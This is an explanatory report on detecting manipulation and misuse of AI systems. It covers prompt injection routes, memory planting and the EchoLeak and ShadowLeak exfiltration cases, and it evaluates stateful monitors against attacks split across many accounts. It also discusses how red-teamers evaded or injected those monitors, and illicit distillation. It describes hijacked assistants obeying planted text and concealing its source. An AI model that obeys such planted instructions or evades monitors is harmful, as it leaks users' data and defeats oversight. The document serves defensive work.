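Some requests are harmful only because of who sends them. A company's security tester and an intruder might both ask an agent to scan a network for weaknesses. Alfano and colleagues treat developing a fix for a security flaw as always harmless and stealing passwords as always harmful. They treat scanning networks and testing their defences, which security professionals call dual-use techniques, as harmful only if the purpose is malicious.

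Monitors raise far more false alarms on security requests than on ordinary coding. Google's selected probe flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7 per cent of harmless security questions and 11.5 per cent of harmless security conversations with several turns. Using a language model didn't solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14 per cent of the harmless security questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 7 per cent but missed 16 per cent of plainly worded attacks, while Flash missed 9 per cent. Reflection AI's probe flagged 5.7 per cent of harmless security requests and 0.56 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, with the same setting for both. Biology and chemistry have a similar problem, and Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than its text classifiers did.

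Part of this comes from how Google's researchers weighted false alarms when they set their thresholds. A false alarm about ordinary traffic counted 25 times as much as one about a harmless security request. That is reasonable for a service whose users mostly have nothing to do with security, but it means defenders bear most of the inconvenience of catching attackers.

Better monitors can reduce these errors only up to a point. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request to scan a network, and five of them are intruders. A monitor that sees only the request must give all 1,000 the same score, so it can only flag all of them or none. The most accurate score is a 0.5 per cent chance that the sender is an intruder. A more capable judge has the same problem, and so does a probe. The activations a probe reads may reveal what the model has inferred from the text, but the model computed them from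 that text, so they contain no other information about the sender.

Longer traces usually give a monitor more evidence. A tester may name a client and ask for a report, while an intruder may ask the agent to hide what it did. But attackers can also invent a client. In one synthetic trace, a user describes the work as the routine retirement of a billing system and asks the agent to overwrite a financial ledger so that nobody can recover it. Reflection AI's probe flagged the request, but Kimi K3 did not. The researchers present this as a success for the probe, and in their scenario it was. However, companies do wipe old systems, and the excerpt doesn't show whether this user had permission.

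The test scores largely leave out this difficulty. The model that labelled the traces for Alfano and colleagues worked from the conversation alone, and it left a chunk unlabelled when its policy questions led to conflicting answers. The evaluation excluded unlabelled chunks, so the 93.1 per cent applies only to cases where the text was clear enough to label. An intruder whose conversation looked exactly like a tester's would probably have counted as harmless.

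An operator can still decide what help to give without knowing the user's intent. It can block help with password theft for everyone, since a legitimate need is rare, and allow network scans but log them. For requests in between, most of the useful evidence is outside the conversation, such as proof that the user owns the network or written permission from the client.

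## How can a team tell that outside content is steering its AI system?

Manipulation often leaves better evidence in a trace than misuse does, because the attacker's text has to reach the model from outside. A full trace records both that text and what the system did next. But a useful assistant reads many emails from strangers and rightly acts on many of them, so the team has to find the runs in which a stranger's text led the system away from what its user wanted.

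### How the text gets in

| Route | What the attacker does | How long the effect can last |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Puts instructions on a page that an agent may open | One run for each agent that opens it |
| Email or calendar invitation | Sends it to someone whose assistant reads their inbox or diary | One run each time the assistant reads it |
| Shared document | Adds a passage to a file that others use | Until somebody removes the passage |
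| Tool description | Adds instructions to the text that explains to the model how to use an outside tool | Until the company disconnects the tool or corrects the text |
| Stored memory | Gets the assistant to save a false fact or preference | Until somebody deletes the entry |
| Message from another agent | Plants text that one agent reads and passes to the next | One run, or longer if the receiving agent saves it |

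Planted text can be invisible to people. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025) describes an alert for prompts that contain characters a model can read but a screen doesn't display. The alert doesn't identify where the characters came from. A malicious user may have added them, an innocent user may have pasted them from elsewhere, or a connected document store may have supplied them. An analyst needs the provenance record to tell whether this is misuse or manipulation.

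The address of a web page can also carry instructions. In its March 2026 guidance on prompt abuse, Microsoft describes a hypothetical finance analyst who receives a link to an article on a trusted news site. An attacker has added an instruction to write a very negative summary after the # sign in the link. Browsers don't send the text after the # sign to the website, and few people look at it, but the analyst's summarising tool pastes the whole address into the model's prompt. The instruction can then bias the summary the analyst reads. The tool sends no data anywhere and makes no unusual call, so a monitor that watches only actions would miss the attack.

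### One-off and lasting hijacks

A hijack lasts beyond a single run when the attacker's text is somewhere the model reads every time, such as its memory or a tool description. An attacker's emailed request for last month's invoices, by contrast, affects only the runs in which the assistant reads that email.

In Microsoft's invented example of lasting manipulation, a finance chief clicks a button on a blog that plants a preference for one cloud supplier in an AI assistant's memory. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant recommends the planted choice, and the company signs a contract for several years. A record of the later conversation would contain no attack, only a memory entry that looks like one of the user's own preferences.

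After a one-off hijack, the team must find every run that read the same page or message. After a lasting hijack, it must also delete the stored text, or each new conversation will start out compromised. An analyst who isn't sure which kind of hijack occurred can repeat the request several times with memory on and several times with it off. If the odd behaviour appears only with memory on, a stored entry is probably responsible.

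Tool descriptions are easier to check. The company can save a copy of each description when it approves the tool, then have software compare the current text with that copy whenever an agent loads the description and send any difference to a person. Most changes will be legitimate updates, but they are rare enough for someone to read each one.

### Signs to look for in the record

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees has an AI office assistant that completes 10,000 tasks a day. It can read email and files, search the web, save memories and send messages.

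The most direct sign of manipulation is an action that the user's request doesn't explain. A second model can check for this by scoring how well each proposed tool call fits the request. In the Oxford benchmark, monitors that judge actions did best on injection. This check is weaker when the request is vague, since "deal with my inbox" could justify almost anything. The team also has to decide whether the second model should read outside content, such as emails. An honest email may explain why the assistant is sending a file to a stranger, but a dishonest one can contain an equally good explanation, and showing it to the second model lets the attacker try to manipulate that model too.

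Another sign is **untrusted text shortly before a sensitive tool call**. The team lists the tools that can do damage, such as sending email or deleting files, and software checks the entries shortly before each such call for an "untrusted" label. This check alone is nearly useless for an assistant that handles email, because almost every run contains untrusted text. It is much more useful if the software also searches the earlier entries for details of the call, such as the recipient's address, and records where each first appeared. In the invoice example, address A first appeared in a stranger's message. An attacker could avoid an exact match by having the model assemble the address from pieces, but then the full address would have no source in the trace, which is also suspicious.

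**A new recipient or destination** is easy to detect. Software compares an email address with those the user has written to in the past year, or a web address with the sites the assistant normally contacts. But new contacts are a normal part of office work, and an attacker may be able to send data through a familiar site.

To detect **a tool sequence outside the baseline**, the team counts how often each tool call follows another in past runs. Suppose that after reading email the assistant searches for files 3 per cent of the time, and that after a file search it emails someone outside the company 2 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the full sequence should occur in 0.06 per cent of runs that begin by reading email. With 5,000 such runs a day, about three innocent runs a day would follow the same path as the invoice theft.

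Measures of usage volume are less useful here. *The invisible attack surface* (Raae_ and Chavarria, 2025) includes a search for accounts with at least 500 requests or 20,000 tokens at night and at weekends over 30 days. That search is suited to finding unapproved scripts and stolen accounts, but it would miss a single hijacked run during working hours.

**Planted marker data** is information that nobody has an honest reason to use, such as a fake invoice with a unique account number. Software searches every outgoing email, web request and tool call for that number. False alarms should be rare, although an employee who forwards a whole folder will cause one. The main weakness is that the method misses attacks that don't touch the fake data. If one invoice in 200 is fake and a hijacked assistant sends 14 at random, the chance that it includes a fake is 1 − (199/200)¹⁴, or about 7 per cent.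 The odds should improve if the fake looks like the most valuable file in the folder, because attackers often want that file. An exact search will still miss the number if the model encodes or rewrites it.

The last sign is **a memory entry with no matching user request**. When the assistant saves something, software checks whether the user requested or at least mentioned it in the same conversation. An assistant that saves preferences unprompted will cause false alarms, for instance when it infers from several requests that someone likes short answers.

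Checking each saved memory against the user's requests can miss an attack that arrives through a link. Many assistants accept links that open a new conversation with the prompt already filled in. If that prompt tells the assistant to remember something, the log may record the attacker's words as the user's own, and the saved memory will seem to match a user request. The builder therefore has to log whether the user typed each prompt or a link filled it in.

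### A detection rule and its mistakes

No single sign is strong enough for this office assistant, so the company combines three of them. When the assistant is about to email someone outside the company, the rule holds the message if all of these are true:

1. The user has not written to the address in the past year.
2. The address first appears in the trace in text with an "untrusted" label.
3. A judge model, which sees only the user's request and the proposed email, answers that the request doesn't call for it.

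The table applies the rule to three invented runs.

| | Planted invoice request | Furniture delivery | Supplier's stolen mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Summarise this morning's email | Get the furniture delivery sorted out | Summarise this morning's email |
| Proposed email | 14 invoices to address A | Office floor plan to address B | 14 invoices to address C |
| New recipient? | Yes | Yes | No |
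| Address first appears in untrusted text? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the request call for it? | No | No | No |
| Result | Correct alert | False alert | Missed attack |

In the furniture case, a new supplier has emailed to say that its delivery firm needs a floor plan, and has given the firm's address. The manager would be happy to send it. But the judge is given only a request about furniture and a floor plan being sent to an unknown recipient, so it flags the message. Giving it the supplier's email as well would fix this mistake, but would also let an attacker fool the judge with a similar email about the invoices.

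In the stolen mailbox case, the attacker has broken into the account of a firm that the manager writes to every week. The rule allows the email because the recipient isn't new. Dropping that condition would catch the attack, but it would also flag almost every reply, because replies usually go to an address that first appears in someone else's message. The judge would then have to sort good replies from bad ones with little help from the rule.

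Suppose a system does 10,000 runs a day, and 1,000 of them send an email outside the company. The recipient is new in 100 of those runs, the address first appears in untrusted text in 40 of those 100, and the judge flags 20 of those 40. That adds up to 400 alerts over a month of 20 working days. If one real attack happens each month, about one alert in 400 is true.

That precision is workable because the rule only holds an email. It would be far too low if each alert locked an account. The assistant can ask the user about the held email, naming the files, the recipient and the message that the address came from. With twenty questions a day among 2,000 employees, each person gets one every 100 working days on average. Answering takes the manager in the furniture case a few seconds, and the same kind of question alerts the manager in the invoice case that someone is trying to steal from the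 company.

### EchoLeak

Research, rather than an alarm, revealed the best-documented flaw of this kind, which was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from it in January 2025 and reported the flaw privately. Microsoft deployed a full fix in May, and the flaw became public in June. The paper's subtitle calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its type, although the researchers only demonstrated it.

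An attacker only had to send an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering an employee's question, it followed the instructions and put confidential information into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically requested the image from that address, which sent the information to the attacker.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' own account, describes how an email got past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier because it read like instructions to a human colleague and never mentioned AI. A check for new destinations would also have had trouble catching the attack, because the request went first to a Microsoft service on Copilot's list of approved sites. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's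 answer didn't show the employee that the email was the source of the problem.

Microsoft rated the Copilot flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the company said nobody had exploited it in the wild. User complaints would have been little help in confirming this because, as Reddy and Gujral note, a victim would have seen what looked like a broken image.

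For Ravia, the core warning sign is that text from outside the organisation refers to information beyond the email itself. A supplier might reasonably ask for a copy of its own invoice, but not for the most sensitive item in the recipient's other documents. A team can look for such references in incoming text, and can also check whether web addresses in the system's answers contain passages from internal files. A plain search would miss encoded passages, so the check should also flag unusually long addresses.

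A company that monitors only its own devices could miss outside content steering its AI system to leak data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with access to a Gmail inbox. Instructions hidden in an email made the agent request a web address that contained private data from the inbox, and this worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The agent runs on the provider's servers, so the request never had to pass through the employee's browser or computer.

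### Planted memories

Microsoft detected attempts to plant memories in AI assistants by examining links, not by noticing odd recommendations. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies, all real businesses promoting themselves, including one security vendor.

The links typically sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button. A click opened the user's assistant with a prompt to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft traced the trend to freely available tools that generate such links. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get more mentions in AI answers.

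These figures count attempts and don't show how many people clicked or how many memories changed. Microsoft says that the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

Microsoft recommends that security teams search emails, Teams messages and click records for links that open an AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt containing a word such as "remember", "trusted", "authoritative", "future" or "cite". The search would also flag harmless links, such as one from a colleague that asks for a summary of a paper and adds "cite the page numbers". It would miss a prompt in another language, or one that says "from now on, prefer this site". A match doesn't prove that the assistant saved anything, so the next step is to check what the assistant has saved in memory for each person who clicked.

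Microsoft advises users to delete any memories they don't recall creating, which is sensible but relies on people opening a settings page. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The references may help because the user can check them, but the explanation is weaker evidence because the planted memory can influence it too.

### The Binance theft

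In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's own AI tools helped them get in. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out the company's findings:

- **June:** An engineer downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were.
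- **September:** A fake recruiter contacted another engineer. After several interviews, the engineer received a coding test that contained malware.
- **20 October:** The attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers.
- **29 October:** The attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from Binance's wallets.

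Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, said that an engineer's laptop might have been compromised and didn't mention AI. The public learned about the AI tool from the investigation that followed, which the company reported on 3 November, two weeks after the attackers had used the tool.

Constantin's account leaves open how the attackers controlled the tool, so we can't assume this was prompt injection. If they typed requests from the engineer's computer, they were misusing the tool through a stolen identity, and a check on whether the tool's actions followed from the user's requests would have found nothing wrong, because the requests came from the attackers. The better sign would have been requests from the engineer's account for things the engineer had never needed before. If the attackers instead planted text for the tool to read, the checks on untrusted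 content would apply.

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* is an interview with Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore. Segal thinks the hack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attackers did, and says none of the other steps required a model. He calls the hack the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

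Segal also recommends that people who receive coding tests run the code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. This works whether or not the user suspects anything. He says the useful advice is "not detection at all", because real interviews also involve running unfamiliar code and he doubts that anyone can offer a reliable way to spot a fake one. Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity in Zoom calls, so he has no obvious commercial reason to play down detection. However, his advice concerns the interview and wouldn't by itself stop an intruder who already had access to the AI tool.

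The Jerusalem Post's earlier article *Binance* reports that Binance plans to spend more on AI-based detection. The attackers took 233 million units of one currency within four minutes, too fast for most investigations. But Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, so even a slow alarm could have saved a lot of money.

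### Detection or prevention by design?

Prevention changes the system so that planted instructions can't take effect, whereas detection only watches for the attack. The argument for prevention is that injections keep working. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a comment on Ravia's post of the same title, had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. He argues that the problem will recur in any system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. On that view, the designer should remove one of the three instead of trying to recognise every attack.

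Least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task, can limit the harm a planted instruction does. An assistant that summarises email doesn't need permission to send any. If it can't send email or contact outside websites, a planted instruction might still distort the summary but can't leak invoices. The drawback is that users lose features they want. Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping email from outsiders apart from internal documents, and accept that Copilot might then ignore relevant information.

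Separating instructions from data is harder to guarantee. Reddy and Gujral propose putting tags around outside text and instructing the model never to obey anything inside them. The model still reads the tagged text in the same stream as everything else, so the tags work only if the model follows that instruction. A stricter design fixes the list of tool calls before the model reads any outside text. That would have protected the invoices, because summarizing doesn't require sending anything. It wouldn't suit the furniture delivery, where the assistant had to read the supplier's email to learn what to do.

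Human approval keeps those tasks possible, but people stop reading approval requests that come too often. If the office assistant asked about all 1,000 outgoing emails a day, each employee would get a request every other day, nearly always about something harmless. The detection rule cuts the total to 20 requests a day. Approval also works only if the request shows the actual recipient and files, because a hijacked model might describe the email as a routine reply.

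Supporters of detection can point out that Copilot already had preventive controls when Aim's researchers attacked it. It removed outside links from answers and restricted where images could come from, but both controls had gaps. Ravia says that, as far as Aim knew, no setting available to customers could have prevented the attack. A company that buys an assistant often can't redesign it, so monitoring may be the only defence the company controls. Unlike a permission setting, monitoring also produces records of who was affected when prevention fails.

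Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email, and Ravia blames a shortage of good training data, since an injection can take almost any tone, topic or language. For the same reason, good test results may not hold for other kinds of injection. Pramod and colleagues built all their injection traces from one style of attack, in which the planted text claims to come from the user. Their best monitors might do worse on an email that reads like an ordinary request from a colleague, although judging actions instead of wording should help. Even a correct alert can come too late to stop an injection, and some alerts don't block anything. For example, the Microsoft product that anas_hadidi describes has a separate alert for jailbreak attempts that it detected but didn't block, because of the customer's settings or low confidence.

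Actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, deletions and sending confidential files, need limits that hold even when every monitor fails. Detection is better suited to actions that are usually legitimate and that the company can pause or reverse.

Biased answers, like the negative news summary in Microsoft's scenario, are difficult for both approaches. The tool is supposed to write summaries, so removing permissions doesn't help, and the attack produces only a paragraph that the analyst has no particular reason to doubt. Removing everything after the # sign would block instructions hidden there, but not instructions in the article itself. If a team suspects a particular passage, it can compare several summaries produced with the passage to several produced without it. That is too expensive to do for every article, but may be worthwhile before a company makes a large investment based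 on one.

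## How is misuse spread over many accounts found?

The trace of the invoice theft contains the whole attack, from the stranger's message to the outgoing email. Someone misusing an AI system can avoid leaving such a trace by splitting the task across several accounts, so that each conversation contains only a fragment. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from 2025 in which attackers targeted about thirty organisations with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They gave it small jobs that sounded like defensive security work, such as mapping a system or checking whether credentials were valid. Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

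### Why one conversation isn't enough

If an attack needs 20 requests, and honest engineers send identical requests every day, a monitor that sees one conversation at a time can't distinguish the attacker from the engineers. It also can't distinguish a security tester from an intruder when both ask for a network scan. But in the 20-request attack, the missing evidence is on the provider's own servers, in the attacker's other conversations.

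Earlier research studied simpler versions of this attack. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), by some of the same researchers, split harmful tasks into plain questions and answers, without agents. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) covered tasks split within one conversation, where a monitor still has access to every part.

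Brown and colleagues built a version of the attack that uses agents and separate accounts. A supervising model is given the real goal and assigns other agents narrow tasks, which it presents as ordinary engineering. The supervisor was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that an attacker could run privately, and the workers were copies of the stronger GPT-5.2. On a set of hard hacking exercises, the supervisor solved none alone and 37 to 40 per cent with the workers. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly all the attacks that stayed within one conversation but only about 20 per cent of the distributed ones.

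### A monitor that remembers other accounts

A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier conversations and uses it to judge new ones. The design that Brown and colleagues propose handles each new request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and its conversation, and scores them for suspicion from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share few words.
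3. Software compares the embedding with the centre of each cluster, which is a group of earlier conversations with similar embeddings. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores the request with its score, and software checks whether the cluster's highest scores add up to enough evidence for a review.
5. If they do, or if the request's own score is high, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious entries in the cluster and allows or refuses it.

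In the third step, the software measures closeness by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. A request at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 against a cluster centred at (1, 0) and 0.8 against one centred at (0, 1). If the minimum score is 0.7, the request joins the second cluster.

The fourth step combines signals that are too weak to act on alone. Suppose the monitor refuses single requests that score 0.9, and reviews a cluster once its four highest scores each exceed 0.3 and total at least 1.8. If a cluster contains requests from four accounts that score 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, each is well below the score for refusal, but they total 1.9, so the language model reads all four together. Its instructions are to treat similar steps in different sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition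 within one session, and not to refuse merely because a text mentions vulnerabilities.

Comparing requests with cluster centres keeps the process fast. If a million earlier conversations fell into 2,000 clusters, each new request would need 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. The language model's review is slow, but it is rare enough that about 99 per cent of traffic has almost no extra delay.

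However, a user can be refused help because of what strangers did. If an engineer's honest question is grouped into a suspicious cluster, the system may refuse it, even though it would have answered the same question a week earlier. The engineer can't see why, and support staff could explain the refusal only by looking at other customers' conversations.

### How much memory helps

Brown and colleagues tested the design on simulated traffic. They hid the attackers' conversations among recorded coding and web-browsing sessions, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

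| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The improvement is real but modest. The tests used 50 attack tasks, so a gap of 11 percentage points amounts to five or six attacks. The researchers ran each test five times, changing the harmless traffic but not the attacks. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, but by then the attacker may have finished much of the work, and could reword the refused request.

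The stateful monitor caught attacks earlier than the standard monitor. At a more sensitive setting, with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, it caught 85 per cent of attacks at a false positive rate of 4.3 per cent. The standard monitor caught as many only at a false positive rate of 9 per cent. On the paper's measure of delay, attackers completed about 25 harmful steps under the stateful monitor, compared with 37 under a standard monitor that caught 68 per cent of attacks. That measure counts a missed attack at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer attacks.

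Detecting misuse would be much harder in real traffic. In the illustration of a provider with 10 million conversations a day, harmful conversations were one in 100,000, about a thousand times rarer than in the harder of these tests. At a false positive rate of 1.47 per cent, that provider would wrongly refuse about 147,000 conversations a day.

Brown and colleagues say the advantage over a standard monitor narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this directly, because the false positive rates differ between the two ratios, but the share of attacks caught does fall. This is probably because more traffic brings more innocent requests that resemble the fragments and end up in the same clusters.

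### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker normally couldn't.

The researchers found that changing the vocabulary of the fragments could scatter them over neighbouring clusters, so each cluster took longer to gather enough evidence for a review. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. They changed the monitor to consult several related clusters for each request and to remove duplicates from the stored evidence.

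Some testers tried prompt injection on the monitor itself, planting fake approvals in the text read by the language model that does the final review. The monitor caught 82 per cent of those sessions.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not built to detect. People looking for a jailbreak try many versions of the same trick, often from new accounts, and the versions end up in the same cluster. As related text built up in other sessions, the monitor flagged more of the harmful requests. Extra text within the same conversation helped only for the first few thousand tokens.

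Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the fragments can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. Their design adds up suspicion scores, so it also works only if the fragments look at least slightly suspicious. Some misuse consists of requests that would score close to zero even when read together.

### Illicit distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. CNAS (2026), a report from a US think tank, notes that developers often use it legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company secretly collects answers on an industrial scale to copy a model's abilities without permission. The individual requests are usually harmless questions about coding or data analysis, so almost all the evidence comes from who sends them and how.

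Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which open accounts elsewhere and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

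The table sets out the main signs that connect such accounts, with an innocent explanation for each.

| Sign | What the records show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment | Accounts in different names use the same card | An employer pays for its staff |
| Synchronised timing | Accounts start and stop together | A class is doing an exercise, or jobs run on a schedule |
| Repeated prompt structure | Thousands of requests follow one template | An application fills in the same template for every user |
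| Narrow subject | Nearly every request exercises one skill | The customer needs only that skill |
| Volume | The group sends far more than similar customers | A product has become popular |

Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, unless they share an innocent cause. Suppose one group of accounts in 1,000 is fraudulent, and each of three signs is 20 times as common among fraudulent groups as among honest ones. If the signs are independent, a group that shows all three is about 89 per cent likely to be fraudulent. But if an insurer buys 200 accounts for its claims staff, those accounts will probably share a payment method, be active in office hours and use a standard prompt. If the first sign makes the other two almost certain, they add almost no evidence, and the probability is only about 2 per cent. A team therefore also needs signs that are rare among honest companies, such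 as false names or stolen cards.

Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's accounts showed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was spreading the work evenly over them. Moonshot used several types of account, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

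Linking accounts to each other is easier than naming the organisation behind them. To identify the organisations, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. For example, some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic says it is highly confident in these attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it hasn't published the underlying records.

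### Larger campaigns that were harder to see

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes much larger campaigns. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than 23 million in the same period to Moonshot, and more than 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba through 25,000 accounts since April. The two periods overlap, so the higher figure could reflect a summer surge or exchanges that Anthropic had missed when it wrote to the senators.

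The September figures show why a limit on each account wouldn't be enough. The averages below are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

| Activity | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
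| Moonshot, passing on its customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

Alibaba's peak rate is one exchange per account every 100 seconds, day and night, which few people could keep up by hand. An account that makes six requests a day looks like an ordinary office worker's.

The text of Moonshot's requests was also less distinctive. Anthropic says Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Those requests came from real people with different jobs and writing styles, so they wouldn't share a template or subject. Alibaba's requests were easier to recognise by their text because its software added the same instruction to each one, telling Claude to write out its reasoning.

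A company can collect a model's outputs without running any suspicious accounts itself. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that people used to reach Claude. A provider might detect a service that resells access, but the eventual buyer of the transcripts would not appear in the provider's records.

Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against these networks. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The first pool used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which hide several of the usual signs. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against the whole operation, and it can require users to prove their identity. But connected accounts don't necessarily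 belong to one customer's operation, because several organisations can use the same proxy accounts. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts that Alibaba also used.

Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A monitor that needs weeks of traffic to identify a campaign reliably may therefore do so only after the other company has what it wanted.

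### What the accused companies say

*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September accusations and that DeepSeek had not replied to a question sent outside office hours. Alibaba had not responded to a request about the June accusation when the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, as calling the claims an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Tian also points out that distillation is common in the industry, which Anthropic accepts.

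China's commerce ministry has been more direct, calling similar accusations by US security agencies groundless and saying Washington wanted to monopolise the AI industry, 林 reports. After the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July of using Anthropic's technology to build its main model, China insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

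Some independent researchers were also unconvinced by the July claims. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that they pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's own technical innovations. That criticism came before Anthropic's September report and concerns how Moonshot built a particular model. A company could collect millions of answers and still owe most of its model's ability to something else. Account records can support the claim that it collected the answers, but they provide little evidence about the source of the model's ability.

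Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips. But it isn't the only accuser, as OpenAI alleged in September that Moonshot had distilled models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### When the work is split between providers

Each provider sees only its own traffic. If the four accounts in the clustering example were with four providers, each provider would see one account with a moderate score, and none would review it. The supervisor in the experiment by Brown and colleagues could run on the attacker's own computer, where no provider would see the overall plan.

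In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI jointly warned that the companies deliberately spread their operations over several providers to avoid detection at any single point. The companies' software can also switch to another route automatically when one is blocked. Two routes can lead to the same model. Anthropic's February account describes networks that used both its own API and outside cloud platforms, where the platform's owner may monitor the traffic, as Amazon does on Bedrock.

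Misusers can also split the work between providers. Anthropic says Zhipu, another Chinese developer, used a rival US company's model to solve computer security problems and Claude mainly to grade the solutions. Zhipu first tried Claude Fable, then moved to models whose safeguards it considered weaker. Anthropic could see the grading, but the rival held most of the evidence of what Zhipu was trying to copy. In the fake dating app case, too, Claude wrote the conversations while other companies' models handled images and suggested replies.

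AI developers share evidence mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as suspected attackers and their methods, and dangerous model abilities. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the exchange as limited to member companies.

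By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, under rules meant to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. The Forum's *Progress Update* also announced plans to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, but it gives no figure for how many attacks the exchanges have exposed. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help detect distillation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

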